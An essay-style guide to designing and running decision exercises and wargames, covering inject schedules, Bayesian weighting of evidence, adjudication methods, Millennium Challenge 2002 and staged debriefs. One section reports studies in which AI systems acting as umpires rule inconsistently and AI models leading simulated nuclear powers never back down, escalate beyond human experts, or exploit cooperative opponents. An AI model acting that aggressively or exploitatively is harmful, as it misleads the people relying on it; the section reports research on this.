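Unlike the students choosing a president, players in Ada Palmer's simulation of a Renaissance papal election have many reasons to hide information from each other. Palmer, a historian and novelist, runs the simulation in her course at the University of Chicago and describes it in *On Progress and Historical Change* (2016). Each student receives a private packet that describes a character's goals, personality, allies and enemies. Cards represent what the character can trade, including money, titles, armies, artists, and marriageable nieces and nephews.

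Private information is a simple way to make a minor role worth playing. In Palmer's papal election, some students play powerful cardinals with a good chance of becoming pope, and others play minor ones with debts to settle. The monarchs of Europe sit in a locked basement room and send secret text messages to their agents upstairs. Other students play vote-counters, a guard and a choir director, who have no vote but can listen and pass on what they hear. In the first four runs, every winner owed his election partly to one of these functionaries. In a more recent run, described in the University of Chicago's *History comes alive during popular UChicago Renaissance course*, a student who played a chef said she had helped to shape events.

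Palmer also moved some cardinals and disputes to different dates. The University of Chicago's *Donning Renaissance costumes, students re-enact 1492 papal elections* gives the year as 1492, but her account places the simulation at around 1490 to 1500, with people and issues that did not quite overlap in reality. Students who know the history therefore can't steer towards the "correct" result and pursue their characters' goals instead.

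Palmer's *Syllabus for HIST 22900/32900* (2017) gives the timetable for autumn 2016, when the election took four 80-minute classes over two weeks. Students wrote three letters in character during that time. Organisers delivered letters between players. If a student wrote to someone outside the game, such as a relative or an old teacher, an organiser replied in that person's name. The reply could bring information or resources, or the person might take action elsewhere. Students who wrote sooner got faster and better replies. Palmer taught the class about the real election only after theirs was over.

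These replies are injects that arrive because a player asked for them, which makes them useful for training people to seek information. They also take a lot of work. *How tea history and a simulated papal election inspired Lent* (2019) reports 53 players and about thirty helpers. At three letters per player, that is 159 letters of at least three pages each, many needing an answer within a day or two. Levine took part in a shorter version, which lasted three days and had about fifty players and several dozen organisers and supporting characters. *Conclave 1492* advertised one for 40 players over four afternoons. The reading is harder to cut. The packets in the recent university run were 40 pages long, which would take 80 minutes to read at two minutes a page, before players met their rivals.

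Because Palmer runs the election repeatedly with new students, she can see which results depend on the players. In the first four runs, the same few cardinals were always the leading candidates, and one of the strongest usually won by a narrow margin. The war that followed was different every time. In one run, the players agreed a peace treaty for all of Europe, but it collapsed after someone assassinated a crown prince. Palmer believes that large forces set the limits in history and individuals determine the details. Her runs are weak evidence for that view, because she gave the strong cardinals their strength and four runs are a small sample. An outcome with a 50% chance in each run would still occur in all four about one time in sixteen.

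Repeated runs are more useful for checking the exercise itself. If the same thing happens whatever the players do, the designer has built it in, perhaps unintentionally. The 2019 essay says that students understand the period far better than they could from ordinary classes, but it does not compare them with students who took such classes.

### The schedule of injects

In the papal election, much of the new information comes from other players, and nobody can predict when it will arrive. To find out how people respond to a particular change in the evidence, the organisers need a schedule that lists when each inject arrives, who receives it, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The schedule should also state what a careful player would infer from the inject and what decision the player must then make. For the Easton exercise, it might look like this.

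| Time and recipient | Message | Source and reliability | Intended inference | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00, doctor | Most patients interviewed ate Easton's salad | Patients' memories, fairly reliable | Easton is more likely to be the source | Close the plant now or test it first |
| 10.00, inspector | A regional bulletin names Easton | Based entirely on the doctor's notes | No change | Whether to treat the bulletin as confirmation |
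| 11.30, director | Swabs from the plant are negative | Laboratory, reliable but misses some contamination | Easton is less likely | Close the plant or let the noon lorries leave |
| 14.00, inspector | The laboratory withdraws the result because the swabs came from another plant | Laboratory's own check, very reliable | Return to the belief held before the test | Whether to recall the salad |

Players see the message and whatever a real message would reveal about its source, while only the organisers see the rest. The final column helps the organisers decide which injects to cut, since one that forces no decision should stay only if they want it as background noise. They also have to plan for players' choices. The bulletin will come out whatever the team does, but the laboratory result can arrive at 11.30 only if the team has ordered a test.

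The bulletin represents a common problem with evidence, in which several reports come from one source. An exercise from Palmer's course could help a designer write such reports. She gives one student a page of Renaissance Latin to copy by hand, the next student copies the copy, and so on for several weeks. Students who read Latin then have to translate the last version and work out where the mistakes arose. A designer can do the same with a witness statement by asking three colleagues in turn to summarise it. The summaries will differ enough to look like separate reports, and each will have lost some of the doubts in the original statement.

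The laboratory's correction deliberately goes to the inspector, although the director received the original result. In real organisations, a correction often reaches someone other than the person who acted on the mistake. The inspector has to realise who needs it. The correction also comes two hours after the lorries have left, when the team has a decision to defend and may be tempted to treat the news as a technicality.

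Silence can also be evidence, but only if someone might have spoken had the facts been different. Suppose there is an even chance of a customer complaint by noon if Easton is the source, and no chance if it isn't. If none arrives by then, the team should suspect Easton less. But if the complaints line is closed for a public holiday, the silence is not evidence, and a good team will check whether the line is open. The organisers have to put planned silences in the schedule, with the reason for each. Otherwise a member of the control team may invent a complaint to be helpful, or players may wait for a reply that the organisers forgot to write.

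### How much each report should change a belief

The schedule shows which way each message should move the players' beliefs. To work out how far, the designer needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that if Easton is the source, there is a 60 per cent chance that most patients will remember eating its salad. If Easton is not the source, the chance is 20 per cent, because the salad is popular. An interview report that most patients remember eating it then has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3.

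Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

There are five plants and at first no reason to suspect one more than another, so the probability that Easton is the source is 0.20. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The interviews multiply the odds by 3, to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. Counting outbreaks gives the same answer. In 100 such outbreaks, Easton would be the source in 20, and the interviews would point to it in 12 of those. They would also point to it in 16 of the other 80. Easton would therefore be the source in 12 of the 28 outbreaks in which the interviews point to it, or 0.43.

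The bulletin should not change the team's estimate, because the regional office had only the doctor's notes and would have named Easton after reading them whether or not the plant was the source. Once the team knows about the interviews, the bulletin is equally probable either way, so its ratio is 1. A team that mistakes it for a new report with a ratio of 3 will multiply the odds again, to 2.25, and reach a probability of 0.69.

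Then the swabs come back negative. Suppose 24 per cent of tests on contaminated plants are negative, compared with 96 per cent of tests on clean ones. The ratio is 24/96, or 1/4.

| Evidence | Correct ratio | Team that traced the bulletin | Team that counted it as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interviews | 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bulletin | 1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Negative swabs | 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

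Whether this difference matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose wrongly staying open does four times as much harm as wrongly closing. If *p* is the probability that Easton is the source, staying open has an expected harm of 4*p* and closing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Closing is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.20. The team at 0.16 should let the lorries leave and the team at 0.36 should close the plant. Both teams understood the test and agree about the harms, but one counted the same interviews twice.

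### Waiting, and decisions that cannot be undone

At ten o'clock both teams' estimates are above the threshold of 0.20, so both should close the plant if they must act immediately. But the test result is due before the lorries leave at noon. If the team that traced the bulletin waits and follows the result, its expected cost is about a quarter lower than if it closes at once. To the team at 0.69, waiting seems pointless because even a negative result would leave its estimate above the threshold. An observer may therefore notice that team's mistake before the swab results arrive, by seeing it lose interest in them.

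Waiting is most valuable before a decision that cannot be undone. Closing the plant commits the town to five days without it. A recall cannot help people who have already eaten the salad from the noon lorries. Cleaning the packing line would make the plant safer, but it would also remove bacteria that a later test might find, so nobody could tell whether Easton was the source. A good exercise includes at least one such choice and a smaller, reversible step, such as holding the lorries for two hours. The observer can then record whether anyone asked what the team would lose by waiting.

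When the test is withdrawn in the afternoon, the careful team's estimate goes from 0.16 back to 0.43. That team was right to let the lorries leave, but it must now recall the salad and close the plant. The team that counted the interviews twice has already closed the plant and has nothing to reverse. To anyone judging by the day's events, the careless team would seem to have done better. This makes the example useful in training, provided that the organisers recorded each team's reasoning at noon.

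Players should hear about the calculation's limits. The designer chose the ratios, and if the interviews had a ratio of 4 instead of 3, the careful team would end at exactly 0.20, where closing and staying open are equally good. Observers should therefore look for the double counting, which is a mistake whatever the ratios are, rather than mark "close the plant" as wrong in itself. Outside an exercise, people rarely agree on a ratio. If the regional office had also telephoned a few new patients, the bulletin would deserve some weight, and two sensible people might disagree about how much.

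Still, rough numbers help a team see where its members disagree. Two players may both want to close the plant, one because she trusts the interviews and the other because he fears an epidemic. A negative test should matter more to her than to him. If each player writes down a probability and, separately, a threshold for closing the plant, they can see this difference before the result comes in.

### How scenarios fail

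A trial run with people who have not seen the scenario will uncover many faults, if the organisers know the signs.

Some scenarios are puzzles with one trick. The Easton exercise could easily become one, since so much depends on noticing that the notes arrived on Monday. Designers can tell this has happened when a team relaxes as soon as somebody spots the trick, while a team that misses it gets little from the day. Nobody can play such a scenario twice, and players may tell the next group the trick. It helps to spread private facts over several decisions and to leave a hard choice after the trick. In Easton, a team that has traced the bulletin must still decide what to do at 0.43 with a test on the way. The papal election avoids the problem because it has no solution, but this also means observers can't mark an answer as right.

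Another fault is a key fact that the players have no way to reach. Every team fails the same way, and afterwards the person who had the fact says that no one asked and she did not know it mattered. If the doctor's packet did not mention that she had sent her notes to the regional office, the players could not discover the shared source however well they reasoned. The designer can catch this by working backwards from each conclusion through the table of facts, checking who has each piece and what would lead them to mention it. The designer can also add a second route to the fact. For example, the bulletin could carry its author's telephone number, with a member of the control team ready to answer.

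Too many injects leave players sorting messages instead of making decisions. Messages go unread, and something the doctor knew at nine still hasn't reached the director by noon. The Red Horizon player who complained that the main issues got lost was dealing with events in Libya, Xinjiang and South Africa during a crisis that was supposed to be about Korea. The Davis Center also quotes a player from the year before who found the many simultaneous events very close to reality, so a designer may want overload. But overload is a fault when the aim is to see how people weigh evidence. In the student-president experiment, even the fully informed groups, who had 48 facts to consider, remembered fewer of the winner's bad points after talking than before. Stasser and Titus suggest that they coped with overload by dropping facts that did not fit their choice.

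Players try to guess what the designer intends, and this is the hardest fault to remove. They may decide that a detail matters because they were told it, or distrust the leading suspect because they assume the obvious answer is never right in a game. This reasoning is sensible in an exercise but becomes a bad habit at work, where nobody is planting clues. Designers can reduce the problem a little by including routine messages that lead nowhere and alarming reports that turn out to be true.

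A more thorough remedy is to let chance determine the answer. Before each run, the organisers can draw one of the five plants at random, then draw the interview and swab results using the percentages given above. This requires extra versions of the materials, but it makes the starting probability of 0.20 and the likelihood ratios true of the exercise. Over many runs, the organisers could also use the Brier score to compare teams' probabilities with the correct answers. Some runs will be dull because all the evidence points the same way, but players who know this can happen have less reason to expect a twist.

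## Running the exercise and deciding what actions achieve

Drawing the contaminated plant at random settles the facts of the outbreak, but someone still has to decide what the players' actions achieve. If the director of public health asks the supermarkets to take Easton's salad off their shelves, for example, someone has to decide whether the supermarkets agree. The players will plan their next step around the answer and may later judge their decision by it, so a careless ruling can teach them something false.

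### One turn

A turn begins when players write down an action. Suppose that at 10.15 the Easton team asks the supermarkets to remove the salad for a day while the laboratory tests the plant. On its form, the team writes what it will do, what it hopes to achieve, how likely it thinks success is, and why the action might succeed or fail. It puts the chance of success at 60 per cent. It writes that the supermarkets might agree because they fear bad publicity, want to look responsible, and can restock from other plants, but that they might refuse because no test has confirmed anything.

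The control team then rules on the action and works out who would notice the result. A staff member playing the supermarkets' buyer phones the director with the answer but adds no new evidence. If the supermarkets agreed, the plant manager soon hears about cancelled orders. The doctor hears nothing unless the director tells her. Any injects due at that time also go out, and the next turn starts from the new situation.

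For each action, a recorder notes the time, the players' reasons and estimated odds, the ruling and the grounds for it, and who learned what. The buyer says yes or no without mentioning that the control team put the chance at 70 per cent. Players learn that number in the debrief, where it helps them tell a poor choice from bad luck.

### Staff, and when to leave the script

Wargaming notes on opanalytics.ca list a facilitator, specialist advisers, observers, liaison officers and adjudicators among the possible control staff. A multi-day exercise should also have a director who keeps it focused on its aim and makes the final decision on changes to the script. Someone has to release the injects on time, and others have to respond as the absent parties. In a control team of three, people will have to take on more than one role. But the adjudicator should not also score the players, because someone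 who has just ruled that a plan failed will find it hard to judge the reasoning behind it fairly.

Players soon do something the writers did not foresee. If they close the Easton plant at ten, no lorries can leave at noon, and the organisers have to drop or rewrite the injects about those lorries. The organisers should also step in when a fault in the materials prevents players from learning a fact they need. They should not rescue a team that is failing through its own decisions, because the exercise is meant to make players deal with the consequences.

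Sometimes the director has to rescue a team anyway because of the timetable. A team that has lost everything by Friday evening can't spend the weekend watching. The director can then announce that play will restart from an artificial position, and keep the original result for the debrief.

### Four ways to rule on an action

The first Prussian wargames used tables and dice. Looser methods, based on the game director's judgement, became more popular as wargaming spread after the Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870 (Hanley, 2017, *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*). Many umpires had found the rules too slow, according to Epstein (2026) in *Thumb on the scale*. Epstein founded a consultancy that designs exercises, and he takes his definitions of the main methods from the US Naval War College's handbook for wargamers.

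In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. Epstein's version uses a 20-sided die. A player who claims a 60 per cent chance must roll at least 9, which 12 of the 20 faces satisfy. The player then adds one to the roll for each reason in favour and subtracts one for each reason against, up to three either way. The Easton team has three reasons for and one against, so it adds 2 and needs to roll at least 7, which raises its chance to 14 in 20, or 70 per cent.

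Rigid rules treat every team alike and let players learn how a choice changes their odds. They suit questions for which there is good data, such as how often a laboratory test misses contamination. But they take a long time to write and do not cover new actions that players try. Players may also learn the rulebook instead of the subject. Under Epstein's rule, a team that claims 80 per cent gets better odds than one that honestly claims 60, which is a bad lesson for people learning to state probabilities. The handbook's version avoids this because its tables do not depend on what the player claims.

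Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rule's result, but the lead adjudicator may change it. In Easton, the adjudicator might decide that fearing bad publicity and wanting to look responsible are the same reason, and cut the bonus from 2 to 1, which lowers the chance to 65 per cent. Players learn that the quality of an argument counts if someone tells them why the number changed. The method needs an adjudicator who knows both the rules and the subject. It fails when the adjudicator overrules only the results that spoil the plan, because players still believe that the rules decided the outcome.

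In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgement alone. An expert can rule on any action, however strange, and explain what the players overlooked. But such experts are scarce, two of them may rule differently, and players may learn to persuade the umpire instead of weighing the evidence. Rank can also influence rulings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), umpires in a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation.

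The wargame designer Tom Mouat favours a method called estimative probability, which Epstein also describes. Each participant writes down the odds that an action will succeed without consulting the others, and all reveal their numbers together. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the chance of success, and a die roll determines the result. If five people say 5, 60, 65, 70 and 75 per cent, the median is 65, while the single low estimate pulls the average down to 55. The organisers also record the spread, since a wide one may be worth discussing.

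Having players estimate each action's chance of success, then rolling a die against the median estimate, gives them regular practice in putting numbers on their beliefs. But it takes time every turn, and players can't vote on a rival's secret action without learning about it, so neutral staff have to estimate the chances of secret actions. If the group shares a mistaken belief, its median will be confident and wrong. The organisers also can't use the results to measure calibration, because the die follows the group's median, and a player who scores well has shown only that she agrees with her colleagues.

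### The umpire as the most powerful player

Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that wargames about unfamiliar problems go wrong partly because designers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are the "dominant players". He explained the reasoning more fully in conference notes from 2011.

Downes-Martin's notes, *Adjudication* (2011), begin with ordinary battles. Physics and long experience show roughly what can happen when two units meet, so an umpire only has to roll dice or choose among known possibilities. Nobody has comparable data on, say, an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there have been few or none. In such a game, the umpire must decide what could happen, what does happen, and what each side hears about it. Umpires usually know no more about such a war than the players do. They are often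 senior people, whose past success makes them overconfident about events they do not understand.

He recommends studying the adjudicators' beliefs and decisions as closely as the players'. He also wants analysts to focus on why players chose as they did, what message they meant to send and what message the other side received. The designers of a 2009 nuclear wargame at the college collected that information from the players but not from the adjudicators.

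The 2013 article limits the argument to games that explore new problems, and exempts those that teach officers about well-understood ones. The argument therefore largely does not apply to a resuscitation drill, but it does apply to an exercise about an unprecedented crisis, even one meant for training, because the players will learn the umpire's theory of how such a crisis works. Studying the umpire reveals this influence but does not remove it.

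*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) examines how professional military wargames fail. One fault it describes, in Epstein's summary, is the "hand wave", in which events break the game's own rules because umpires have lost track of their assumptions. Umpires can guard against this by writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling, which also gives players something to challenge later. Epstein also cites a UK Ministry of Defence handbook that recommends rotating umpires. Rotation keeps one person's theory from governing the whole exercise, but if parallel teams have different umpires, their results can't be compared fairly. It is better to rotate between sessions and keep one umpire for all the teams within each session.

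Having a panel make the rulings reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of mistakes that its members share. An outsider who did not write the scenario can catch some of those mistakes by reading a sample of rulings, ideally during a trial run, when the organisers can still make changes.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most disputed case of controllers overriding the players is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined live troops with simulated ones. It was meant to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. The American side was called Blue, and Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing Red force.

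Van Riper faced an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, and he struck first. The National Security Archive (2024), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, reports that Red defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, using commercial ships and other unconventional means. According to Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience worked out the losses from the simulated missile hits, and the control group then ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

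A fault in the simulation prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down weapons launched from aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by those weapons, Blue got back only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. Van Riper concluded that the controllers had started with the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue and worked backwards.

From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders for Red directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers planned to switch off air defences near a flight route and had Red's troops surrender two islands that Blue lacked the strength to attack. When Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

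The organisers had practical reasons, most of them recorded in Van Riper's report. Blue had not created the conditions for its landings, but live troops were due to carry them out and the simulation had to match the live events. A computer that handled the simulated deployment had too little memory to stop and restart. There were too few staff to play fully through the night. In its final report, the command defended the exercise's ambition as necessary for testing ideas with real headquarters, and called the exercise the most realistic assessment of those ideas so far. The command also conceded that its controls on Red eventually led to a scripted ending and assured a Blue victory.

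The two sides therefore disagree less about what the controllers did than about what the exercise could still prove. Refloating the ships was defensible because thousands of people had work to do in the following weeks. It was not defensible to claim afterwards that the exercise had confirmed the new ideas, but War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* reports that the deputy commander made that claim and that the command never released an independent analysis.

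Van Riper's report also shows how scripting can mislead trainees. On 1 August, the Blue commander told a review session that a planned raid showed the value of a new intelligence method. By Van Riper's account, the information for the raid had come directly from the control group, whose staff later worked backwards to connect it with the intelligence database, so Blue's officers were learning to trust a method that had not produced the result. This is the version of one party, whom the controllers had overruled, but it is specific enough to check against the exercise records.

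The warnings Blue received before the attack offered a more useful lesson. An intelligence summary of 15 July noted that Red appeared to be practising a nearly simultaneous strike on an important American target. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft for the attack flew a rehearsal, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. The organisers could have restored every ship and still asked Blue's staff how they had interpreted these warnings.

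### How far AI umpires agree with themselves

Human umpires rarely rule on the same action twice, so their consistency is hard to measure. Epstein measured the consistency of AI systems acting as umpires instead. He used 378 logged actions from nine games of an exercise about a security incident involving AI agents. Scripts had supplied the players' moves, each with stated odds and reasons for and against it. He kept every die roll and changed only the source of the number that the roll had to reach.

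The rulebook described above supplied the rigid rulings. For the semi-rigid and free methods, he used two AI systems, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of four AI systems from different developers supplied median estimates. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook required 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Under the free method, Gemini required 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

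Epstein then had Opus and Gemini rule on the same actions again. The final column shows how often a judge reversed its own result.

| Adjudicator | Successes out of 378 | Results that differ from the rulebook's | Results that change on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | none |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Free, Opus 5 | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
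| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | not repeated |

Each game had 42 actions, so a second run would change about one to three results per game under semi-rigid rules and about six under free judgement. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed more results than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, by roughly 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

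The panel changed 40 results but raised the number of successes by only eight, because many changes cancelled out. An organiser who checked only whether the umpire was generous or harsh overall would have missed the changes that cancelled out, though players whose plans failed would have noticed them.

Some of the exercise's published conclusions were fragile too. One depended on only 15 rulings. It changed under four of the six AI set-ups that Epstein tried, and again whenever he reran a judge. Another depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run, but failed in one game when he reran a judge.

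Epstein expected semi-rigid judges to be more consistent because they start from a fixed number, the roll required by the rulebook. Gemini kept that number in 93 per cent of its rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent. The panel's members disagreed no more over rulings that differed from the rulebook than over the rest, so disagreement did not help identify those rulings. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

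None of this shows which rulings were right. A faulty rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time, and no human experts ruled on the same actions for comparison. The judges also knew less about each game than a human umpire would, and the scripted players could not react to a ruling. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Epstein's consultancy, the Long Game Project, built the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods. He also used Anthropic's Claude model family, which includes Opus, to write the analysis scripts and draft the text.

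Even so, the result is a reason for organisers to give an AI umpire a written rule to start from, and to have it rule twice on any action that could decide the exercise. If the two rulings differ, a person should decide. Parallel teams that take the same action for the same reasons should get the same ruling, because otherwise a comparison between the teams will partly reflect inconsistency in the umpire's rulings.

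### AI systems in absent roles

An AI system can also answer as a minister, a journalist or a rival when nobody is available to play the role. That would help with a task such as the 159 letters in Palmer's papal election. But these systems may not make the same choices people would.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Deadlines also changed their play. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one.

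Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show how people would have acted. For that comparison he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found AI systems considerably more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The systems were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. AI systems differ from one another too. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, and found that Google's systems exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Developers have since released newer systems, which may behave differently.

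A rival who never backs down will teach players that offers are pointless, so the organisers should have people play the roles in which a concession or a change of mind matters, and use AI for routine correspondence. The AI should receive only the facts its character knows, and staff should read each reply before it goes out. Before the exercise, the organisers can test the character by sending it the same offer ten times. If it accepts five times and threatens war the other five, the players' success would depend on luck.

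### Stress, consent and stopping

Pressure belongs in an exercise only when the aim requires it, such as testing a handover between tired shifts. If the organisers want to see how people weigh conflicting reports, exhausting the players only makes the results harder to interpret. Players who work through the night also need somewhere to sleep or a lift home.

Before people agree to take part, the invitation should tell them the hours, any distressing subjects, what the organisers will record and who will see it, especially if that includes an employer. It should also say that some information in the story will be false. Players' consent to this covers only the story, so staff should never deceive them about their real jobs, families or safety. Someone whose manager has sent them may find it hard to refuse, so the organisers can offer a quieter role, such as recorder, without asking for a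 reason.

Anyone present should be able to halt play with an agreed phrase such as "stop exercise". "Help" is unsuitable because a character might say it. The person who calls the halt does not have to justify it on the spot, and someone outside the adjudication team decides whether and when to restart. Staff should stop play without waiting for the phrase if anyone is hurt, ill or too distressed to continue, or if a real emergency begins.

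Exercise staff should use a distinct phrase, such as "this is real", to introduce facts from outside the story. When Gmail failed during Red Horizon in 2022, players could reasonably have taken the outage for part of the plot. People outside the exercise can also mistake its messages for real ones, so every message should include the word "exercise". If a fictional bulletin about contaminated salad still reaches a real shop, play should stop until someone has phoned the shop.

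## Debriefing in stages

Organisers can split the debrief into four sessions and decide separately what each one may disclose, so that players discuss their decisions while they still remember them but don't learn too much before play ends. When play stops on Friday evening, the Easton team may believe that two separate reports point to the plant, because nobody has told them that the bulletin repeats the doctor's interviews. If the organisers explain this that evening, the players will have less to discover on Saturday, but if they review nothing until Sunday, the players will have forgotten why they acted as they did.

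| Session | Purpose | Questions | Length | What the organisers withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause during play | Record what players believe before later events change it | What do you think is happening, and how sure are you? What would change your mind? | 5 minutes | Anything players have not learned in the story, and any opinion of their plan |
| Evening review | Find one habit to change the next day | What did each of you know when you decided? Which report should have changed your mind? | 45 minutes | Hidden facts, later injects, other teams' secrets and the umpire's odds |
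| Final session | Compare players' beliefs with the whole picture | Who had the missing fact, and who could have asked for it? Was the decision sound on what you knew? | 2 to 4 hours | The true answer, until players have judged their decisions |
| Follow-up | Find out what people remember and use | What did you decide to change? When did you last do it at work? | 1 hour, four to eight weeks later | Players' own notes, until they have tried to recall them |

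The lengths are rules of thumb. The order of disclosure is also based more on reasoning than on experiments, because trials comparing ways of debriefing have mostly used short tasks in which the organisers had no information to withhold for the next day.

### Pausing without giving a hint

During a pause, each player writes down a probability and a reason without talking to the others, and then play continues. The organisers should schedule the pauses in advance and stop every team at the same points. If they stop play only when a team is about to make a mistake, players will soon learn to treat a pause as a warning.

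Many instructors dislike pausing a simulation because it breaks the illusion. *Effects of post-scenario debriefing versus stop-and-go debriefing in medical simulation training* (Schober, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pauses also harm learning. Fifty medical students in Amsterdam each tried to resuscitate a mannequin. Half discussed their performance with an instructor for 15 minutes afterwards. The other half had three five-minute discussions, two during the scenario and one after it ended. Four weeks later, the students repeated the scenario without help, and two researchers scored the videos on a scale from −28 to 32.

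Students who had a single debrief averaged 24.10 points, and those who had pauses averaged 23.75. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.46 to 1.77 points, which excludes the three-point difference the researchers considered meaningful. The students with pauses did not report more stress. Although the scoring system was new and unvalidated, the trial is fairly good evidence that two short interruptions do little harm when people are learning a well-defined procedure.

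Pausing a crisis game also gives players thinking time they would not have in a real crisis. Organisers who want to see how people decide under pressure can pause just after a decision, before players learn the result.

### One evening's review

Suppose the organisers spread the Easton exercise over three days and hold back the laboratory's correction until Saturday morning. On Friday, one team hears about the interviews, the bulletin and the negative swabs, and the director closes the plant at 11.50. During the pauses, the players write down these probabilities that Easton was the source.

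| Pause | Director | Doctor | Inspector | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the interviews | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| After the bulletin | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| After the swabs | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The facilitator meets this team alone, because in a joint session a team that had traced the bulletin would explain it to the others. She spends the first 15 minutes reconstructing what each person knew at 11.50. A recorder reads the log aloud up to that minute, and the players say what they had read or heard by then. If the director mentions something he learned in the afternoon, she asks him to leave it out. ODI, a London think tank, advises holding such reviews immediately, while memories are fresh. But even after a few hours, people confuse what they knew with what they found out later.

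She then shows the team the table, which none of them has seen. The director began at 0.55 and the doctor at 0.45, although both had heard the same interviews. When the facilitator asks why, the director mentions an anonymous caller who told him that Easton had failed its last hygiene inspection. The inspector replies that all five plants passed. Neither had mentioned these facts earlier. Players may share facts from their own packets, but the recorder should note that these came out only in the review.

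Next, the facilitator looks for evidence that should have changed the players' minds. For each report, she asks how likely it would have been if Easton were the source, and how likely if it were not. The laboratory had told the team that a negative result is four times as likely from a clean plant as from a contaminated one. On that figure, the inspector should have lowered his estimate from 0.75 to about 0.43, but he lowered it only to 0.70. He explains that he doesn't trust swabs. That may be reasonable, but he never told the others or asked the laboratory how it had taken these.

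The bulletin is more awkward to discuss. All four players raised their estimates when it arrived, and none asked what it was based on. The facilitator asks the same two questions about it as about the other reports. If the team answers that the regional office would be unlikely to name a clean plant, she writes this down and moves on. She could give the answer away by raising an eyebrow or spending twice as long on the bulletin as on anything else. The organisers can prevent this by choosing a facilitator who has not read the hidden parts of the script, although that person will miss some useful questions.

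In the last ten minutes, the team chooses one change for Saturday that an observer will be able to see, so "be more sceptical" will not do. This team decides to ask the sender what a report is based on before anyone changes a probability because of it. If they do this on Saturday, they may telephone the bulletin's author and discover the double counting themselves. Saturday's review begins by checking whether they asked about sources.

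### Reviewing successes as well as failures

*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US government health agency AHRQ, follows a similar order but also has teams discuss what went well and how to repeat it. Players tend to skip this step because success does not seem to need an explanation.

*After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) studied the effect of reviewing successes as well as problems. It followed 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit on a navigation course. Each soldier memorized a route, then walked it alone without a map, trying to reach about five points. After every exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with each soldier. In one company, the commanders asked only about problems. In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to success, and each soldier finished by naming three things to improve or keep.

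Over the next week's exercises, soldiers who also reviewed their successes improved faster, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The researchers interviewed ten soldiers from each company. At first, the soldiers gave more causes for their failures than for their successes, and saw more connections between those causes. This gap gradually closed during the course.

The army did not allow the researchers to assign soldiers individually, so each company used one method, with its own commanders and in a different week. Any of these differences between the companies could explain the result. The army also ruled out a group with no review, so the study cannot show how much either method helped compared with no review.

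Organisers of exercises about uncertain evidence have another reason to review successes, because some teams succeed by luck. If they reviewed only failures, they would miss a team that closed the right plant even though it had counted the same interviews twice.

### Disclosing everything on the last day

On Sunday the players can hear everything, but the organisers should withhold the answer until late in the session because, as the experiments on outcome bias showed, people cannot simply ignore a result once they know it. Before hearing it, each player writes down a final probability for Easton and rates the team's main decisions.

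The players then read out the private facts from their packets, and the organisers show the full table of who knew what. The group can trace how the doctor's notes passed from person to person and came back as the inspector's news, and work out who could have asked whom, and when. After that, the organisers name the contaminated plant and reveal the odds behind the umpire's rulings.

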